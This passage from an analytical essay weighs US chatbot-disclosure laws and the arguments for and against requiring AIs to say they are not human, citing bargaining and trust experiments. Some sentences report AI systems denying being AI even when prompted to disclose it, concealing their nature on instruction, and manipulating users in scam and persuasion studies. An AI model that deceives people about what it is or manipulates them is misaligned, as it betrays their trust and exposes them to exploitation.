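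State attorneys general are becoming more active. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. The lawsuit is pending. In 2025, California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Such staff could pose as customers to test chatbots, which would help enforce rules that depend on how a bot answers a question.

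### Could federal law override the states?

The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws, but by late November 2026 no federal statute had overridden them. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order alone can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's broad AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based mainly on notices.

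In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement in which it argues that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. Even if the commission's theory succeeded, it would be hard to apply to a rule like Maine's, because telling customers they are dealing with a bot helps prevent the kind of deception the commission exists to stop.

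Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general consumer law, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. Most disclosure duties should therefore survive it, because Maine's law and AB 1609 apply to businesses that use chatbots, and many of the companion rules protect minors. One of the bill's sponsors now wants it to set only a minimum standard, which would leave stricter state laws in place.

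### The main laws compared

| Law | What triggers the duty | When to disclose | Who enforces it | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001, in force since 2019 | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity and deceive about content, for a sale or vote | No set time | Attorney general, through general consumer law | None confirmed |
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | Clear request in a consumer transaction, or high-risk service by a licensed professional | When asked, or at the start of a high-risk service | Division of Consumer Protection | None confirmed |
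| Maine, 2025 | Reasonable consumer may take the bot for a human | No set time | State, under the Unfair Trade Practices Act | None confirmed |
| New York companion law, in force since 2025 | Use of a companion chatbot | Regularly | Attorney general, for the 2027 rules on minors | None confirmed |
| California SB 243, in force since 2026 | Companion chatbot that could mislead a reasonable person, or any user known to be a minor | Reminders every three hours for minors | Injured users | None confirmed |
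| California AB 1609, from January 2027 | Large company's service bot likely to pass for human | No set time | Public prosecutors | Not yet in force |
| General ban on deception | Misleading statement or omission that affects consumers' decisions | No set time | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Settlements over fake people, including Ashley Madison and NGL |

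## Arguments for and against requiring disclosure

Critics of disclosure duties argue that labels make people cooperate less and so destroy value. Supporters argue that people are entitled to know what they are dealing with, that undisclosed AIs can exploit them, and that people will stop trusting each other if anyone they talk to might be a machine. Each argument depends partly on factual claims that the experiments can test.

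### The efficiency argument

The case against a duty has a simple structure:

1. People cooperate less with an AI when they know what it is.
2. Cooperation is valuable.
3. So the law should sometimes let an AI hide what it is.

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues made a cautious argument against requiring disclosure, using the example of a help desk bot that could solve a customer's problem quickly if she didn't insist on waiting for a person. *Human-Machine Interactions*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where one of the researchers works, adds that such bots might help people faster if they could pass as human.

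People cooperate less with a labelled AI in most one-to-one games, though not when they could first talk to an agent that played fairly. How valuable that cooperation is depends partly on who loses when it falls. When someone defected in the prisoner's dilemma with ChatGPT, the person the AI represented lost 4 units, but the defector gained 3 of them, so only one was lost overall. In the stag hunt, the defector lost 3 units and the person the AI represented lost 7.

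ChatGPT always cooperated in both games, so the fall in human cooperation that Dvorak and colleagues measured implies these changes in average earnings:

| Game | Person facing the AI | Person the AI represents | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +0.21 | −0.28 | −0.07 |
| Stag hunt | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.60 |

The penalty reduces the pair's earnings by less than 1% in the prisoner's dilemma and by about 4% in the stag hunt. The efficiency argument is therefore strongest where both sides want the same thing, as at a help desk, and weak in haggling, where the two sides are mainly deciding who gets the money. In the three-player game, labels also moved money between players but hardly changed the total in mixed groups.

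Losses to those who deploy AI can fall on individuals. Godazgar and colleagues point out that someone choosing an AI delegate may have to weigh its skill against the social disadvantage of being represented by AI. That disadvantage could matter a good deal to people who bargain badly and have the most to gain from help. When the deployer is a lender or a shop, a customer who refuses keeps her money, and whether she is worse off depends on whether she would have regretted the purchase.

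Total earnings can also hide an unfair split. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people didn't know that some of their counterparts were using an AI. The researchers suggest that the AI delegates' proposals were accepted readily partly because people trusted them as they would a cooperative human, and that disclosure might remove this advantage. But they also warn that a delegate could increase total earnings while taking an unfair share from people without AI help, and they want future studies to measure how evenly the gains are divided.

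According to *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who mistake an AI teammate for a human may be less productive because they spend effort building a relationship that the AI doesn't need. Labels also helped trustors find the more generous bots. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give a bot negative feedback, since they don't have to worry about embarrassing it.

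The law should permit concealment only where a label leaves both sides worse off and honest methods can't recover the loss. Advising people to treat the bot as a human did not work. But Yasseri and colleagues cite evidence that rewards and punishments reduce the bias against machine partners, and an AI that talks to people and plays fairly can do the same. That leaves fairly few cases in which concealment should be allowed.

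### The consent problem

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that efficiency alone can't justify hiding a bot, and that concealment would violate the autonomy and dignity of the people who deal with it unless they consent. But a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances.

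One argument against requiring disclosure is an analogy with blind auditions. Major orchestras have musicians audition out of sight so that the jury can't favour men, which helps the orchestra hire better players. If people accept this because it leads to better hiring, they might also accept not knowing whether they are dealing with a machine because it leads to better cooperation.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also explain that the comparison with blind auditions fails because those auditions are fairer as well as more efficient, and there is no need to be fairer to machines for the machines' sake. Hiding that a bot is a bot increases efficiency but shows somewhat less respect for the person being deceived.

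A blind audition also differs from passing a bot off as human because the jury can see the screen, so its members know that something is being kept from them, and nobody tells them that the violinist is a man. The nearest equivalent for a bot would be a notice reading "You may be talking to a person or an AI." People in the ChatGPT games had roughly this information, and they treated their unknown partners much as they treated humans. Such a notice could therefore preserve most of the cooperation without a lie. However, it wouldn't satisfy the European Union's rule, which requires a notice that the counterpart is not human, and it would mislead people if a company used only bots.

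Researchers who deceive participants face a similar problem. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on using bots in experiments, explains that a strict reading of respect for persons rules out most deception unless participants have agreed to be deceived. Psychologists allow deception if the benefits justify it and researchers tell participants the truth afterwards. But participants know they are in a study and chose to join it, which isn't true of a customer who answers the phone.

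Virginia Dignum, who leads a research group on AI ethics at Umeå University, favours giving people the option to find out afterwards whether they dealt with an AI. She also said in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* that when she calls customer service with a simple question, "I just want to get my answer." Her two remarks are consistent if people can choose whether to use their right to know.

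In *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, hopes people will have a right to know when they are dealing with a bot in most situations, and at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that contact with another person has benefits that are hard to measure, so developers pursuing efficiency can easily overlook them. Talal Rahwan, who led the bot experiment, declines to take a position on the ethics but says that a blanket policy may not always be best.

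These positions are closer than they look. Bargaining nearly always puts somebody's money at risk, so even Mittelstadt's minimum covers it, though that minimum might not cover Dignum's simple question.

A general policy of letting bots go undisclosed would also apply to people who never agreed to it. Individuals could instead register their consent, as people in some countries register to refuse sales calls, and disclosure could be waived only for those on the list. People who joined would know that any caller might be a machine, as the unlabelled players in the ChatGPT games did.

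### The autonomy argument

Supporters of required disclosure can argue that people are entitled to facts that would change their decisions, and that whether a counterpart is an AI is often such a fact. The experiments can test only the second claim. The 80% fall in loan sales is strong evidence for it, and the 11% fall in responses from truck drivers is weak evidence. The finding that a label made no difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't support it.

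A company that hides its bot because customers would otherwise hang up has already accepted that customers care whether they are talking to a bot. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* makes the same point about experiments, where researchers deceive participants because they expect them to behave differently without the deception.

The same 80% is also the best evidence that disclosure is expensive. Suppose a label leads a share x of customers to refuse a deal they would otherwise have made. Let v be the value of allowing each of them to decide with the relevant fact, and c what the customer and the company together lose when the deal falls through. The net benefit of the label for each customer contacted is

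x · v − x · c = x(v − c)

A larger behavioural effect raises x, which increases the benefit and the cost of disclosure in the same proportion. This makes the decision about disclosure more important, but the right decision still depends on whether v is greater than c. If customers would have regretted the deals, c may be negative, which would make the label worthwhile even for someone who puts no value on autonomy.

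Researchers could measure part of v by asking what people will pay to deal with a human. Fu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that some responders in an experiment by Erlei and colleagues chose a human opponent even at a cost to themselves. That suggests v is above zero for many people, though these choices don't separate a wish to know from a dislike of AI.

The moral part of the argument is too broad as it stands. Some customers would refuse to buy from a salesperson if they knew her religion, but few people think they are entitled to that information. Keeping it private protects her from discrimination, whereas a bot has no comparable interest. This distinction works well for a company's sales bot but less well for an AI delegate, whose user may lose money to what amounts to a prejudice against negotiating through an AI.

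The argument also supports disclosing more than the fact that the counterpart is an AI. If people are entitled to facts that would change their decisions, they have a good claim to know whom the AI serves and what it has been instructed to do, since learning these things changed behaviour in several experiments. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on consent and social robots, argues that a robot that conceals its real dangers denies people the information they need to consent. A sales bot can also leave customers without that information, even if it tells them it is an AI.

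### The protection argument

People are more generous to humans than to AIs and trust them more, so an AI that passes for human receives more generosity and trust. The protection argument is that the AI's owner can exploit this, and that a label would put people on their guard.

In the main bargaining experiments, undisclosed AIs mostly treated people well. ChatGPT offered more than people did, and unlabelled GPT-4o trustees returned more than human ones. But researchers had given these systems minimal or harmless instructions, so their conduct is weak evidence of how a bot would behave if a company told it to get the highest price.

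The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from crime. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship over weeks of texting and then push the victim into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficked workers, and found that scam operations already used language models widely. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the messaging and trust-building that AI could most easily take over.

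They also ran a week-long experiment with 22 people, who each thought they were texting two humans. One was really a language model. Participants trusted it more than the human operator, and 46% of them (about ten people) complied with its request, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. The result is alarming, but the sample was small, and the experiment compared a hidden AI with a human. It didn't test a labelled AI, although a romance scam would probably fail if the victim knew they were texting an AI.

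Criminals are also the people least likely to obey a disclosure law. Gressel and colleagues report that the authorities catch fewer than one in 2,000 of the people behind these scams. At that rate, by the earlier deterrence formula, a penalty would have to exceed 2,000 times the gain from hiding the AI. Putting the duty on the companies that make the models could help more, but the systems they tested denied being AI even when explicitly prompted to disclose it.

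There is less evidence about lawful businesses. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between humans. But the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers. An AI can evidently take a larger share in some conditions, but that doesn't show that it gains by hiding that it is an AI.

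Disclosure might make some people easier to exploit. Fu and colleagues also cite experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), who asked people to imagine negotiating as consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when the other side was an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds. If this also happens in real negotiations, telling customers they are dealing with an AI could lead some of them to trust the price more.

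There is good evidence that undisclosed AIs can exploit trust and that criminals use them to do so, but little evidence that lawful businesses do it systematically. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether they do, because the companies hold the records of what their bots told customers.

### The social trust argument

In a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the law should forbid making or distributing AIs that pass as human. He called them "counterfeit people" and, in the passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". In an interview quoted on jmason.ie (2026), he proposed stiff penalties, "same as we do for counterfeit money", and said companies should be ashamed of making their AI more human.

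One argument for requiring disclosure compares fake people to forged money. A forged banknote harms the person who accepts it and also makes everyone else more suspicious of real notes. Similarly, if convincing fake people become common, people may stop believing what strangers tell them, and contracts and promises depend on that belief. Gausen and colleagues also worry that people who can never rule out that they are talking to an AI will become suspicious by default and find ordinary conversation more tiring.

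A rough calculation with the trust game suggests that a small share of hidden bots could make trusting strangers unprofitable, even if people remained as trustworthy as before. A trustor who sends 1 to a human typically gets back about 1.11. If a share s of partners are hidden bots that return nothing, she gets back 1.11 · (1 − s) on average, which is less than she sent once s exceeds about 10%, or one bot for every nine people. Reliable labels would let her avoid the bots and keep trusting people.

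But hidden bots can also raise trust in strangers. In one case, trustors who couldn't tell bots from people attributed some of the bots' generosity to people.

People in the ChatGPT games were generous to unknown partners, which counts against the idea that uncertainty alone destroys trust. But they had no chance to learn from experience, and their generosity may only reflect habits formed among humans, which take time to change.

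*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives reasons to expect that disclosure would change how people bargain. People in its experiment kept proposing fair trades although they weren't rewarded for fairness, perhaps because they believed the other players were humans who valued it. The researchers suggest that people might bargain more aggressively if they realised they were facing AIs that concede easily, or might lose their sense of fairness altogether after repeated dealings with AIs that take as much as they can. The study didn't test either prediction.

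In a related experiment, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people's trust in AI in general fell after one conversation with a manipulative AI, whether or not an interface had exposed its tactics as they talked. The researchers measured trust after debriefing everyone, so the fall could reflect the manipulation or the discovery of it. The fall was also in trust in AI, while Dennett's argument depends on a loss of trust in people.

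Critics think Dennett overstated his case. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls his essay alarmist. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions points out that people create simulated people for fun, for marketing and to get more work done, and that Dennett's complaint covers all person-like AI, not only copies of real people. A disclosure duty is milder than his ban, and a clearly labelled chatbot does little to make people doubt each other, even if it has a human name.

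### At the start, on request or afterwards

If people don't suspect they are dealing with an AI, only a notice at the start will tell them in time to affect their decision. Such a notice also reduces cooperation more than other forms of disclosure, because it informs people who would have been content not to know.

Disclosure on request has a smaller downside, because only people who care enough to ask are told. Gausen and colleagues favour it as a minimum, alongside other notices. A company that rents a model can leave a label off its website, but a model trained to answer honestly would do so in every product, including phone calls, where there is no screen to show a label. People who enjoy role-play with a chatbot could continue uninterrupted, and a fraudster would have to risk being asked or find a way to suppress the answer. Current models don't meet this standard, as they have shown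 when simply instructed to hide that they are AI.

Gausen and colleagues also considered a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any system identify itself. They rejected it because many people would never hear of it, an English phrase would work poorly for speakers of other languages, and anyone trying to disable it would know which words to target. Utah's rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on how a customer words the question.

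Disclosing the AI after the conversation preserves cooperation during it, and may be enough for a simple question to a help desk. In a sale, late disclosure protects the customer only if she can still cancel. A rule could give her that right for a week after she learns that the seller was an AI. The company would then profit from hiding its bot only if customers still wanted the deal once they knew. Whether they kept the deal would test the efficiency argument better than a laboratory game does. But customers would have to read the notice, and some would cancel out of anger at the deception.

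### Rules that go beyond the label

A rule could require the AI to name its beneficiary, but this would mainly help a person's AI delegate, not whoever bargains with it.

Disclosing the AI's aim and instructions protects people better, at least from persuasion. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The researchers suggest borrowing from the European Union's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. A similar rule could require a haggling bot to state whether it uses a customer's data to estimate what she will pay.

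Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that such disclosures could also hurt a government or charity that uses a chatbot for a good cause. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* targets bad conduct more directly by pointing out manipulative tactics. It reduced the AI's effect on people's beliefs and lowered their trust in the AI's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations. If such tools flag only real manipulation, they are less likely than a general warning to hurt an honest chatbot.

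A right to deal with a human lets people act on an AI label. Many would use it, though far from all. In the three-player game, players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind made 63% of their two-player deals with the human and 37% with the supposed AI. But the right is expensive for companies, and California's version doesn't guarantee customers a better offer.

Digital credentials that verify identity, like those the European Commission suggests, would suit AI agents that negotiate for people or companies. But Gausen and colleagues warn that tools for tracing AI content leave much of the work to users, who have to know the tools exist and understand the results. Detecting an AI voice during a live call is also still unsolved. Credentials are therefore more practical where software can check them automatically, as on a marketplace, than in a phone call from a stranger.

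Lawmakers could also regulate what an AI does, labeled or not, by forbidding it to invent rival buyers, set false deadlines or recommend a product that its information suggests is worse for the customer. These rules directly address the harm raised in the protection argument, and would have helped in the index fund experiment, where disclosing the bank's interest did not help. Independent testing, which Dvorak and colleagues recommend for building public trust, could also check whether companies comply.

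Testers would have to check the terms people get as well as whether they get a deal. Godazgar and colleagues point out that a safeguard tracking only who takes part can miss unequal gains, and most of the penalty in their game came from worse terms. Deciding which terms are unfair is harder, because the law generally allows a human seller to hold out for the highest price a customer will pay.

Conduct rules can't replace disclosure for anyone who accepts the autonomy argument. Even if a bot posing as a person gives a customer a fair price, the company has withheld a fact that might have led her to go elsewhere.
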